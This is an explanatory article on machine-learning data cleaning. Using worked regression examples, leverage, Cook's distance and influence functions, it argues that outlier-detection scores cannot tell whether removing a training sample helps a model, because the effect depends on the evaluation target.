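# Why outlier detection is not enough for data cleaning: a sample's effect on training depends on the learning task

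## Data cleaning and how outlier detectors score a sample

Data cleaning means finding faulty entries in a dataset and repairing or removing them. In machine learning (ML), the data are used to train a model, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and bad examples can make a bad model. A common way to look for them is outlier detection. A detector scores each example by how unusual it is compared with the rest, and the person cleaning the data removes the examples with the highest scores. These scores depend only on the data, but whether removing an example would improve the model also depends on what the model is for.

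### What it means for a sample to help or harm

The examples from which a model learns form its training set. Each one, here called a sample, consists of an input, such as a photograph or the floor area of a house, and in supervised learning also a label, the answer the model should give for that input: "cat", or the price. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, write a sample as $z = (x, y)$, with $x$ for the input and $y$ for the label. The model has adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, and a loss function $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on a sample: the larger the loss, the worse the answer. Training is a search for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $N$ samples of the training set,

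$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell(z_n;\theta).$$

Suppose five patients of a clinic waited 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 days for a test result, and the clinic wants to tell the next patient what to expect. The model has no input, so it is a single number $\theta$, and the five waits are the labels. If the loss is the squared error $(\theta - y)^2$, the best $\theta$ is the mean, 4 days.

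No such shortcut exists for large models, so training adjusts their parameters in small steps, using the gradient of the loss. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter, and it shows which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss. At $\theta = 3$, the gradient for the ten-day wait is $2(3-10) = -14$, so the loss on that sample falls as $\theta$ rises. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training procedure, repeatedly picks a few samples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction.

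A low loss on the training set is weak evidence that a model will work on new samples, because the model can memorise the samples it was trained on. Developers therefore hold back other samples, called the validation set, to compare versions of the model and decide when to stop training.

A learning task, then, has four parts: what the model is to predict, the loss, the model with its training procedure, and the evaluation target. The evaluation target is the data and the measure by which people judge the finished model. The measure may be accuracy, but it may also be fairness between groups or robustness to disturbed inputs. With the task fixed, a sample's removal effect has a definite value. Write $L$ for the loss on the evaluation target and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters that training finds without the sample $z$. Then

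$$\text{removal effect of } z = L(\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(\hat\theta).$$

A sample helps training if its removal effect is positive, meaning that the loss goes up when the sample is removed, and harms training if the effect is negative.

At the clinic, removing the ten-day wait from the training data changes the predicted wait from 4 days to 2.5. If the next patient waits 3 days, the squared error is 1 with the sample and 0.25 without it, so the removal effect is −0.75 and the sample is harmful. If the next patient waits 5 days, the squared error is 1 with the sample and 6.25 without it, so the removal effect is +5.25 and the sample is helpful. The sample, loss and model are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the evaluation target.

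Hara and colleagues define data cleaning as finding a subset of the training set whose removal gives a more accurate model. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, likewise describes the aim as improving overall performance by removing "bad" training data. Statisticians have had other aims. In *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (1993), a manual for industrial quality control, Iglewicz and Hoaglin treat an outlier mainly as a clue to something in the production or measuring process. They advise analysts to record every outlier, look for its cause, and keep it in the analysis if they find no cause, even when it looks like an error.

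### From a table of numbers to a score

An outlier detector takes a table with one row per sample. The columns usually hold the inputs, and the user may add the label as another column. The detector returns an outlier score for each row, and the user picks a cut-off above which a sample counts as an outlier. The statisticians Barnett and Lewis define an outlier as an observation that "appears to be inconsistent" with the rest of the data, and Iglewicz and Hoaglin adopt this definition. It does not specify what counts as inconsistent, so each detector uses its own criterion.

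The oldest recipe works on one column and measures distance from the mean. With $\bar x$ for the mean of the column and $s$ for its standard deviation, the typical size of a deviation from the mean, the z-score is

$$Z_i = \frac{x_i - \bar x}{s}.$$

A popular rule flags every value whose z-score is above 3 or below −3. Iglewicz and Hoaglin try it on ten numbers, eight of them between 2.1 and 2.6 and the other two 8.2 and 8.3. The two large values are obvious by eye, but their z-scores are only 1.87 and 1.91 because they raise the mean and the standard deviation used to compute the scores. No z-score in a column of $n$ values can exceed $(n-1)/\sqrt n$, which is 2.85 for ten values, so the rule cannot flag anything in a column that small.

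The remedy is to replace both ingredients with ones that a few wild values cannot move. The median $\tilde x$, the middle value, takes the place of the mean. The median absolute deviation (MAD) takes the place of the standard deviation: list how far each value lies from the median, ignoring sign, and take the middle of that list. The modified z-score is

$$M_i = \frac{0.6745\,(x_i - \tilde x)}{\text{MAD}},$$

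where the constant puts the result on the same scale as an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest a cut-off of 3.5. For their ten numbers the median is 2.45 and the MAD is 0.15, and the two strangers now score 25.86 and 26.31.

Both formulas look at one column at a time and so overlook odd combinations. Mahalanobis distance takes whole rows. It needs the vector of column means $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of how strongly each pair of columns varies together, and gives

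$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

If height and weight have a correlation of 0.9, a person two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of about 2.1. A person two standard deviations taller but two standard deviations lighter than average has a distance of about 8.9, even though each measurement is just as far from its mean.

A single centre and spread describe data poorly when the data form several clusters. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) introduced the Local Outlier Factor, which compares each sample with its neighbours. The user chooses a number of neighbours $k$, and the method then scores a sample $p$ as follows.

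1. Find the $k$ nearest neighbours of $p$. Do the same for every other sample $o$, and call the distance from $o$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour its k-distance.
2. For each neighbour $o$ of $p$, compute the reachability distance, $\max\{\text{k-distance}(o),\, d(p,o)\}$. This is the ordinary distance $d(p,o)$, except that very short distances are rounded up so that chance closeness counts for less.
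3. Average these reachability distances and take the inverse. The result is the local density around $p$.
4. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by the local density of $p$. This ratio is the Local Outlier Factor.

The ratio is close to 1 for a sample deep inside a clump, whether the clump is tight or loose. It is well above 1 for a sample in much emptier space than its neighbours. Among the clinic's five waits, with $k=2$, the waits of 1 to 4 days each have an average reachability distance of 1.5 and score exactly 1. The ten-day wait has an average of 6.5 and scores 6.5/1.5, or about 4.33.

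Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, dropped the idea of describing normal data at all. Their method counts how many random cuts it takes to leave a sample on its own. It draws a random subset of the data, picks a column at random, picks a random value between the lowest and the highest in that column, and splits the subset there. It goes on splitting each part until every sample is alone or the process reaches a depth limit. The whole sequence of splits is a tree, and the number of splits on the way to a sample $x$ is its path length $h(x)$. In an illustration by Liu and colleagues, which lecture slides from the University of Bucharest reproduce, a point inside the crowd needs 12 cuts and a point outside it needs 4. Many trees together give an average path length $E[h(x)]$, and the score is

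$$s(x) = 2^{-E[h(x)]/c(\psi)}, \qquad c(\psi) = 2H_{\psi-1} - \frac{2(\psi-1)}{\psi},$$

where $\psi$ is the size of the subset and $H_m = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$. The divisor $c(\psi)$ makes scores from subsets of different sizes comparable. Short paths give scores near 1.

For a single column nobody needs to grow any trees. Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, set out an exact formula for the average path length over infinitely many trees, each grown on all the data without a depth limit. Every gap between adjacent values contributes its length divided by the distance from $x$ to the far end of the gap. The ten-day wait gets $\tfrac19+\tfrac18+\tfrac17+\tfrac66 \approx 1.38$ cuts, because two times out of three the very first cut falls in the wide gap between 4 and 10. The three-day wait gets $\tfrac12+1+1+\tfrac67 \approx 3.36$. With $c(5) \approx 2.57$ the scores are 0.69 and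 0.40. These are the four scores for all five waits:

| Wait (days) | z-score | Modified z-score | Local Outlier Factor ($k=2$) | Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | −1.35 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 2 | −0.57 | −0.67 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 3 | −0.28 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.70 | 4.72 | 4.33 | 0.69 |

Distances between raw pixel values mean little, so for images and other complex data people often use an autoencoder. This is a neural network in two halves. The encoder $f$ squeezes the input into a short list of numbers, and the decoder $g$ tries to rebuild the input from that list. Training adjusts both halves to make the rebuilt inputs resemble the originals. The outlier score is the reconstruction error that remains,

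$$r(x) = \lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2.$$

The short list can hold only patterns that many samples share, so an input that breaks those patterns comes out distorted. Principal component analysis, an older statistical technique that replaces many columns with a few weighted sums of them, gives the same kind of score.

### What the scores leave out

Each of these scores is a function of one row and the other rows in the table. The formulas do not include the learning task's loss, its trained model or its evaluation target. An autoencoder has its own loss and trained network, but that loss measures how well the network copies its inputs, so somebody training a price model and somebody training a fraud model on the same table would get the same reconstruction errors. At the clinic, the effect of removing the ten-day wait changed from −0.75 to +5.25 when the next patient's wait changed, but every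 number in the ten-day wait's row of the table stayed the same.

The formula does not take the task into account, but the user can apply some knowledge of it when choosing which columns to include, how many neighbours to count and where to put the cut-off. For example, an analyst who knows that a model will serve a children's hospital can leave out the age column so that the detector does not flag the infants.

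Detectors also differ in what they flag. All four scores in the table rank the ten-day wait highest, but at the usual cut-offs the modified z-score flags it and the plain z-score does not. Breunig and colleagues show a more basic difference with a data set of 502 points: a loose clump of 400, a tight clump of 100, one point far from everything, and one point just outside the tight clump. An older kind of detector flags points that have too few others within a fixed distance. If that distance is short enough to flag the point beside the tight clump, the detector also flags points throughout the loose clump, because they lie further apart. The Local Outlier Factor flags the point beside the tight clump without flagging the loose clump.

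Two detectors can rank the same pair of samples in opposite order. In the height and weight example, suppose a simple autoencoder keeps one number per person, the position along the diagonal on which height and weight rise together. A giant six units above average in both lies exactly on that diagonal and so has a reconstruction error of zero, but a Mahalanobis distance of 6.2. Someone one unit taller and one unit lighter than average has a higher reconstruction error, 2, but a lower Mahalanobis distance, 4.5.

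Even a single detector can judge the same sample differently depending on which other samples are in the data. Berti-Equille, Loh and Thirumuruganathan (2019), in *Are Outlier Detection Methods Resilient to Sampling?*, ran seven detectors on whole data sets and on random subsets of them, and checked whether they found the same outliers. Most of the detectors did poorly. The three-standard-deviations rule was the most consistent across the real data sets, and the Local Outlier Factor tended to be the least consistent, probably because removing data disrupts the local densities it relies on. There is no outside standard for deciding which result is right. *PIDForest* (2019), which proposes a successor to Isolation Forest, states that there is "no crisp definition of ground truth" for what an anomaly is.

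### Unusual, wrong, influential, harmful

Much of the confusion about outliers in training data comes from treating four different properties as one. A sample is unusual if it stands out from the rest of the data. It is wrongly recorded if its input or label is incorrect. It is influential if training without it would give a noticeably different model, whether better or worse. It is harmful if its removal effect is negative. For any two of these properties, a sample can have one without the other. A model that predicts current house prices from past sales can illustrate this.

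| Pair | How they come apart |
|---|---|
| Unusual, wrongly recorded | A castle sells for eleven million, and the clerk enters the sum correctly. |
| Unusual, influential | An enormous house sells for exactly the price that a line fitted to all the other sales predicts. Without it the line stays where it was. |
| Unusual, harmful | The data contain one houseboat, and without it the model has nothing to go on when somebody wants to sell another. |
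| Wrongly recorded, influential | The clerk types 301,000 for 310,000, once, among fifty thousand sales. |
| Wrongly recorded, harmful | A sale from 1995, entered correctly, drags down the predictions of today's prices. |
| Influential, harmful | The only sale so far in a new district shifts the predictions for the whole district, and shifts them closer to the truth. |

The enormous house has high leverage, meaning that its extreme input gives it the potential to pull a fitted line, but in this case it has little effect on the line. A sample that does much harm must also be influential, because if removing a sample leaves the model unchanged, the loss is unchanged too. But an unusual sample need not have any of the other three properties.

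Outlier detectors can miss wrong values and flag correct ones. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give a made-up list of twenty measurements, four of which come from an instrument with an incorrect setting. One of the four reads 17.64 among values between 7 and 8, so it is easy to spot, but the other three blend in. The boxplot rule, a standard way of flagging values far outside the middle half of the data, flags at least one value in about 23% of clean samples of twenty drawn from a normal distribution, and in 52% of samples of a hundred. Both kinds of error are common in sensor data. A water gauge stuck at a plausible level produces wrong readings that no z-score will flag, while a flash flood produces a correct reading that looks like a fault. The California Department of Water Resources' *Outlier Detection Test Best Practices* (2026) therefore aims to limit both the wrong data that its tests miss and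 the correct data that they flag, and it lists flatlines as well as spikes among the features to look for.

Hara and colleagues note that outlier detection is a typical way to clean a training set, but that the abnormal samples it finds are not necessarily influential. *Make Every Example Count* (2023), a paper on noisy text data, says it is hard even to define outliers, and the harm they may do, without reference to a task.

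### From "cleaning before ML" to "cleaning for ML"

No outlier score is enough on its own to tell whether removing a sample will improve a model. The same sample, with the same score, can help one learning task and harm another, and a sample with an unremarkable score can harm a model. Outlier scores can still be useful hints, and in some settings very good ones.

Database researchers long treated cleaning as a step to finish before training, but they have come to a similar view. Neutatz, Chen and colleagues (2021) named this change in the title of their paper, *From Cleaning Before ML to Cleaning for ML*. Cleaning before ML looks for quality problems in a data set without considering how the data will be used. They call this inefficient and say it can, "counterintuitively", make the application worse. Cleaning for ML uses signals from the application to decide what to clean. An early benchmark,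 *CleanML* (2019), gave some reason for the change when it found that cleaning outliers mostly had an insignificant impact on classifier performance.

Comet, a system presented in *Step-by-Step Data Cleaning Recommendations to Improve ML Prediction Accuracy* (Mohammed, Naumann and Harmouch, 2025), recommends which column of a table to clean next, on the premise that errors are not equally disruptive to an ML model. It adds artificial errors to a column in two steps, measures how far the model's accuracy drops at each step, and extends the trend backwards to predict how much accuracy would improve if the column were cleaned. After the user has cleaned some entries, Comet measures the accuracy again and restores the old entries if it has fallen. In the paper's tests, accuracy was on average 5 percentage points higher with Comet than with other methods of choosing what to clean. An outlier detector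 does not measure the model's accuracy, so it provides no basis for restoring a dirty entry.

Judging data by its effect on a model takes a lot of computation. Comet has to measure the model repeatedly, even though it judges only columns, of which a table may have a few dozen. Computing the exact effect of removing each sample would require retraining the model once per sample, which Hara and colleagues call demanding even for a training set of about a hundred. An outlier score does not require training the final model, which largely explains why people keep using it. Neutatz and colleagues argue that even methods that track a model's accuracy are too narrow, because they are local to that model and ignore what the whole application means and what its users want from it.

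## How one sample changes a fitted model: a regression worked by hand

Retraining a large model once per sample takes too much compute, but a model with one parameter can be retrained by hand. Suppose a farming cooperative has records of five fields. The input $x$ is the number of sacks of fertiliser spread on a field, and the label $y$ is the extra grain the field yielded, in tonnes. Four fields got 1, 2, 3 and 4 sacks and yielded 1.2, 1.8, 3.3 and 3.7 extra tonnes respectively. The fifth got 10 sacks, and its label will change during the example. Without fertiliser there is no extra grain, so the cooperative fits a straight line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, where $\theta$ is the gain per sack.

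The difference between a sample's label and the model's prediction, $e_i = y_i - \hat\theta x_i$, is its residual. Least squares regression picks the $\theta$ with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

The five inputs are the same numbers as the clinic's five waits, so they have the same outlier scores. The ten-sack field has a modified z-score of 4.72, above the cut-off of 3.5, regardless of how much grain the field gave. Somebody who cleans the data by outlier score will remove it first.

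### One outlier, three results

Suppose the ten-sack field gave 10 extra tonnes. Then $\hat\theta = 129.5/130 = 0.996$ with the field and $29.5/30 = 0.983$ without it. The evaluation target is four test fields with 1, 2, 3 and 4 sacks, each gaining exactly one tonne per sack. The mean squared error on them is 0.0001 with the outlier in the training data and 0.0021 without it. Both errors are tiny, but removing the outlier makes the error about nineteen times larger, so the outlier helps.

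Now suppose the field gave only 4 extra tonnes, because the crop could not use more than about four sacks. The slope drops to $69.5/130 = 0.535$, and the error on the same test fields is 1.62. Removing the outlier brings the slope back to 0.983 and the error down to 0.002. In this case the outlier harms the model, so it would be right to remove it because of its outlier score.

Now the training data stay the same, including the label of 4 tonnes, and only the evaluation target changes. A farmer plans to spread eight sacks on a field that will gain 4 tonnes. The model trained with the outlier predicts 4.28 tonnes, a squared error of 0.08, while the model trained without it predicts 7.87 tonnes, a squared error of 15.0. The outlier greatly reduces the error here because it is the only training sample that shows what happens at high doses.

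A straight line cannot rise and then level off, so neither model is good at both low and high doses. The outlier moves the line away from the first kind of field and towards the second. For squared error and a single slope, the removal effect has a simple form that shows this. Let $\theta^*$ be the slope that fits the evaluation target best, and $c$ the mean of the squared inputs in the target. Then

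$$\text{removal effect} = c\,(\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta)\,(\hat\theta_{-z} + \hat\theta - 2\theta^*).$$

The first bracket is how far the slope moves when the sample is removed, and it depends only on the training data. The target's slope $\theta^*$ appears only in the second bracket, which changes sign when $\theta^*$ is 0.759, halfway between the two fitted slopes. The outlier with the label of 4 is harmful if the target fields gain more than 0.759 tonnes per sack and helpful if they gain less. It is therefore harmful for the test fields with small doses, which gain 1 tonne per sack, and helpful for the eight-sack field, which gains 0.5.

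### Leverage, residuals and Cook's distance

Statisticians have long had formulas for the first bracket, the movement of the fit. One ingredient is leverage, the amount by which the model's prediction for a sample changes when that sample's own label changes by one unit. For a line through the origin it is

$$h_i = \frac{x_i^2}{\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

The ten-sack field has a leverage of $100/130 = 0.77$, so raising its label by one tonne raises its prediction by 0.77 tonnes. The leverages of all samples add up to the number of parameters, which is 1 here, so those of the other four fields add up to 0.23.

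Leverage is another outlier score, because it depends only on the inputs. In a regression with an intercept, it equals a constant plus a rescaled squared Mahalanobis distance. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 20* (2015) notes that the same inputs have the same leverages whether the labels are rates of economic mobility or Bigfoot sightings.

The residual depends on the label, but on its own it is a poor guide to influence. A sample with high leverage pulls the fit towards itself, which makes its residual small. When the ten-sack field yields 4 tonnes, its residual is −1.35. The three-sack and four-sack fields have larger residuals, 1.70 and 1.56, although nothing is wrong with them. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) shows the same effect in a cluster of 47 stars. For most of the stars, light intensity rises with surface temperature, but four giant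 stars pull the least squares line so far that it slopes downwards. The giants' residuals are no larger than those of some ordinary stars.

Leverage and residual together give the exact change in the fit. Removing sample $i$ takes $x_i y_i$ off the top of the fraction for $\hat\theta$ and $x_i^2$ off the bottom. Writing $y_i$ as $\hat\theta x_i + e_i$ and rearranging gives

$$\hat\theta_{-i} = \hat\theta - \frac{x_i\, e_i}{(1-h_i)\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

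For the field that gave 4 tonnes, the second term is $10 \times (-1.346) / (0.231 \times 130) = -0.449$, and subtracting it from 0.535 gives the slope of 0.983 again. With several input columns, $\theta$ becomes a vector and $X$ stands for the table of inputs, and the formula reads

$$\hat\theta_{-i} = \hat\theta - \frac{(X^\top X)^{-1} x_i\, e_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i.$$

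A single fit therefore gives the exact result of leaving out each sample in turn. This shortcut is specific to least squares. For other models, influence functions approximate the result.

The division by $1-h_i$ matters most for outliers. In a large data set, a typical leverage is close to zero and the division changes little, but as a leverage approaches 1, the effect of deleting the sample can become very large. *Bayesian measures of leverage and influence* (2025) compares several ways of perturbing a sample's weight and shows that measures that delete the sample tend to infinity at high leverage, while a measure that doubles its weight does not.

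Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, turned the change in the fit into a single number per sample. Cook's distance adds up the squared changes in all the predictions on the training inputs and divides by $p$, the number of parameters, and by $s^2$, the estimated variance of the noise in the labels:

$$D_i = \frac{\sum_j (\hat y_j - \hat y_{j,-i})^2}{p\,s^2} = \frac{e_i^2}{p\,s^2}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}.$$

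Here $\hat y_j$ is the prediction for sample $j$, and $\hat y_{j,-i}$ is the prediction for the same sample after training without sample $i$. The field with ten sacks has a Cook's distance of 0.33 if it gave 10 tonnes and 12.9 if it gave 4 tonnes.

Different samples can have the same distance. In one of Cook's examples, a sample with a leverage of 0.9 and a residual of one standard error has the same distance as a sample with a leverage of 0.25 and a residual of 5.2 standard errors. Cook also computed the distances for a well-known set of American employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The most influential year was 1951, the first full year of the Korean War. The largest residual relative to its standard error was in 1956 and the highest leverage was in 1962, so ranking the years by either measure alone would not have put 1951 first.

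Cook's distance measures how far the predictions move, not whether they improve. Cook also proposed a variant that measures how far a single prediction moves, such as the gain from eight sacks, but it still does not compare that prediction with the field's actual gain. A small Cook's distance does limit how much any such prediction can change relative to its standard error.

### Outliers on the trend and ordinary inputs off it

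An outlier that lies on the trend has high leverage but little influence. In a Carnegie Mellon University lecture, the line fitted to a cloud of points has a slope of 1.96. Adding a point far outside the cloud in both directions, but in line with it, changes the slope to 2.00. Adding a point whose two coordinates are each quite typical, but unusual in combination, changes it to 1.69 instead. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Example*, a teaching page, lowers only the label of one high-leverage point in twenty, and the share of the variation in the labels that the line explains falls from 89% to 10%.

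A sample can be valuable even if it has little influence on the fit in one data set. The four ordinary fields gave a slope close to 1 by themselves, but with different noise in their labels they might have given 0.9 or 1.1. If the straight line is the right model and the noise in each label has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the fitted slope is $\sigma^2/\sum_i x_i^2$. This is $\sigma^2/130$ with the ten-sack field, and more than four times as large, $\sigma^2/30$, without it. *Econometric applications of high-breakdown robust regression techniques* (2017) calls such samples "very valuable" for the precision they give.

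*Information-Based Optimal Subdata Selection for Big Data Linear Regression* (Wang, Yang and Stufken, 2017) uses this fact to choose which rows to fit when a table is too large for an ordinary computer to fit in full. One of its examples, a table of chemical sensor data, has 4.2 million rows. The method goes through the input columns and keeps rows with very low or very high values. An outlier detector run on the inputs would tend to discard the same rows. If rows are chosen at random for a subset of fixed size, the variance of the estimates cannot fall below a certain level, however large the full table is. The variance of the slopes can go to zero with the extreme rows as the full table grows, because a larger table contains more extreme values to choose from.

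This advantage depends on a straight line being the right model, and it is the wrong one for a crop that stops responding after four sacks. In *Subdata Selection for Measurement-Constrained Linear Regression under Model Misspecification*, Kong, Yang and Zhong (2026) observe that most methods for choosing a subset assume a correct model. They propose choosing samples by the expected loss of the resulting predictions, which is still meaningful when the model has the wrong shape.

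An ordinary input with a wrong label can also do harm, and scores computed only from the inputs cannot detect it. If the ten-sack field yields 10 tonnes, as before, but a clerk records the four-sack field's yield as 7.3 instead of 3.7, the slope becomes 1.107 and the error on the test fields with small doses is 0.086. The input of 4 has a modified z-score of only 0.67, and even the label of 7.3 scores only 1.28 among the five labels. Removing the mislabeled sample would reduce the error to 0.0003. An outlier detector on the inputs flags the ten-sack field instead, and removing that field raises the error to 1.61, because it was limiting how much the wrong label could raise the slope.

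Iglewicz and Hoaglin give a similar example with ten points. Eight lie close together, exactly on the line $y = x$. A ninth, at (13, 13.3), is far from them but almost on the line, and they call it "beneficial" because it suggests that the relationship holds over a wider range. The tenth, at (10, 5), is well off the line. The slope fitted to all ten points is 0.769. Removing the beneficial outlier changes it to −0.805, because the point at (10, 5) then has more influence on the fit.

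Removing one harmful sample may reveal little of its effect if a similar sample remains. Suppose the cooperative has two ten-sack fields that each gave 4 tonnes. The error on the test fields with small doses is then 2.06. Removing either field lowers the error by 0.43, but removing both lowers it by 2.06, far more than the two separate reductions combined. Testing the removal of every possible group would reveal such cases, but a data set of realistic size has too many groups to test.

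### What if the detector sees the labels?

The detector so far used only the inputs. A better one could also use the labels to distinguish a ten-sack field that yielded 10 tonnes from one that yielded 4, but it would have to check whether the input and label fit together. Adding the label as a separate column doesn't help, because the label's modified z-score is 3.01 for 10 tonnes and only 0.67 for 4.

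Rousseeuw and Hubert's outlier map separates good leverage points from bad ones. It first fits the line by least trimmed squares, which minimises the sum of only the smallest squared residuals, for example the smallest four out of five, so that a few bad samples cannot move the line far. It then plots each sample's residual from that line against the distance of its input from the bulk of the inputs. A sample with an unusual input is a good leverage point if its residual is small and a bad one if its residual is large. The ten-sack field is a good leverage point with 10 tonnes and a bad one with 4 tonnes, which is 5.83 tonnes below the line fitted to the other four fields.

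Two simpler diagnostics agree. The studentised residual compares a sample's label with the prediction of a model trained without it and divides the difference by its standard error. COVRATIO, which Chen, in *Leverage and Influence*, describes, compares the precision of the estimates with and without a sample. For one parameter it is the estimated variance of the slope without the sample divided by the estimated variance with it, so a value above 1 means that removal makes the slope less precise. Here are the results for the ten-sack field:

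| | Gave 10 tonnes; test fields with 1–4 sacks | Gave 4 tonnes; test fields with 1–4 sacks | Gave 4 tonnes; test field with 8 sacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified z-score of the input | 4.72 | 4.72 | 4.72 |
| Leverage | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Studentised residual | 0.28 | −9.7 | −9.7 |
| Cook's distance | 0.33 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| COVRATIO | 5.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Error with the sample | 0.0001 | 1.62 | 0.08 |
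| Error without the sample | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 15.0 |
| Removal effect | +0.0020 | −1.62 | +14.9 |

The objection holds for the test fields with small doses. COVRATIO correctly indicates keeping the field that gave 10 tonnes and removing the one that gave 4. But when the test field has eight sacks, the removal effect changes from −1.62 to +14.9, while every diagnostic stays the same because the training set has not changed.

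No method can tell from these five records alone whether the sample is useful or harmful. The label of 4 may be a true measurement of a crop that has had enough fertiliser, or a clerk may have written 4 for 10. If the label is true, a field with eight sacks gains about 4 tonnes and the sample is useful for predicting that. If it is an error, the field gains about 8 tonnes and the sample is harmful. Rousseeuw and Hubert stress that the four giant stars are correct observations of a different population, and that flagging a sample is only the start of an analysis. The Carnegie Mellon lecture accepts deleting burn patients from a study of a cancer drug because the study is about cancer. A study of burns would need those same records.

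### Why no cut-off works for both targets

The argument also holds for other data and models, whenever a rule removes every sample whose score exceeds a cut-off and the score is computed from the training data alone. This includes scores that use the labels or the trained model's loss on its own training samples. Suppose a sample is harmful for one evaluation target and helpful for another. Because the sample has a single score, the rule either removes it for both targets or keeps it for both, and is wrong for one of them. Changing the cut-off can only change which target that is. A user can set a different cut-off for each target, but then the user is supplying the information about the target that the score lacks.

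Any sample, outlier or not, helps on some conceivable target and harms on another if removing it changes the model's prediction for even one input. Both targets can consist of that input alone, with different labels. If the label is the prediction of the model trained with the sample, that model has no error and the model trained without the sample has some, so the sample is helpful. If the label is the prediction of the model trained without the sample, the errors are reversed and the sample is harmful.

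The argument shows that a score computed from the training data cannot be right for every conceivable target, but many of these targets are absurd, so outlier scores and removal effects may still be related in practice. People mostly test a model on data that resemble the bulk of its training data, and on such data a sample far from the common trend will often make the model's predictions worse. Influence also follows patterns, and *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) relates a sample's average influence to features such as its distance from the decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one answer to another.

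We can calculate how common high doses must be before the outlier is worth keeping. Suppose the field gave 4 tonnes, and the cooperative will use the model for a mixture of fields. Some get eight sacks and gain 4 tonnes, and the rest are spread evenly over one to four sacks and gain one tonne per sack. Removing the outlier has an effect of +14.9 for the eight-sack fields and −1.62 for the rest, so the average effect is zero when 9.8% of the fields get eight sacks. The cooperative does better to keep the outlier only if the share is higher than that.

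## Influence functions: estimating a sample's effect without retraining

The exact shortcut for least squares does not work for neural networks, but calculus gives an estimate, which statisticians call an influence function. The idea comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it into machine learning in 2017.

### From a small change of weight to a removal effect

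Removing a sample is too abrupt a change for a derivative to describe directly, so the derivation starts by lowering the sample's weight slightly and working out how the trained model responds. It then assumes that the model keeps responding at the same rate until the weight reaches zero. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) sets out these steps.

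1. Write $J(\theta)$ for the average loss over the $N$ training samples, in which each has a weight of $1/N$. Take an amount $\epsilon$ off the weight of the sample $z$, so that the objective becomes $J(\theta) - \epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)$. At $\epsilon = 0$ the sample counts in full, and at $\epsilon = 1/N$ it is gone.
2. At the best parameters $\theta(\epsilon)$ the gradient of this objective is zero, so $\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) - \epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$. Because this is true for every $\epsilon$, the derivative of the left side with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too. At $\epsilon = 0$ that gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = \nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$. Here $H$ is the mean Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.
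3. Solve for the rate of change and multiply it by $1/N$, the whole weight of the sample:

$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac1N\, H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

4. Multiply this movement by the slope of the evaluation loss $L$:

$$\text{removal effect of } z \approx \frac1N\,\nabla L(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

The last factor, the sample's own gradient, varies from sample to sample. The first factor, the gradient of the evaluation loss, depends on the evaluation target, and outlier scores have no equivalent term. The Hessian describes the training set as a whole. Where it is large, the other samples constrain the parameters strongly, so removing one sample changes the parameters little.

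Papers use different sign conventions for a sample's effect. Koh and Liang computed the effect of raising a sample's weight, and *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the result without the sample from the result with it. Both methods give harmful samples a positive score, whereas an estimate of the effect of removing a harmful sample is negative.

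The formula takes little compute to apply to many samples because the product $H^{-1}\nabla L$ is the same for all of them. After computing it once, the user needs only one gradient per training sample. *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (2026) reports timings for a small model that interprets spectra for the Ariel space mission. With five training sets of 6,810 samples each, influence estimates for every sample took 75 seconds, whereas retraining without each sample in turn would have taken about 24 hours.

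### The fertiliser fields again

The ten-sack field that gave 4 tonnes has a residual of −1.346, so the gradient of its squared error is $-2 \times 10 \times (-1.346) = 26.9$. The mean Hessian is twice the mean squared input, $2 \times 130/5 = 52$. The predicted change in the slope is

$$\frac15 \times \frac{26.9}{52} = 0.104,$$

but the slope actually changes by 0.449.

The formula uses the curvature of the loss with the outlier still in the data, but the other four fields constrain the slope much less on their own. Dividing the prediction by $30/130$, which is one minus the outlier's leverage, gives the exact answer.

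The evaluation gradient still does its job in the uncorrected formula:

| | Test fields with 1–4 sacks | Test field with 8 sacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the evaluation loss | −6.98 | +4.43 |
| Predicted change in the slope | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Influence estimate | −0.72 | +0.46 |
| True removal effect | −1.62 | +14.9 |

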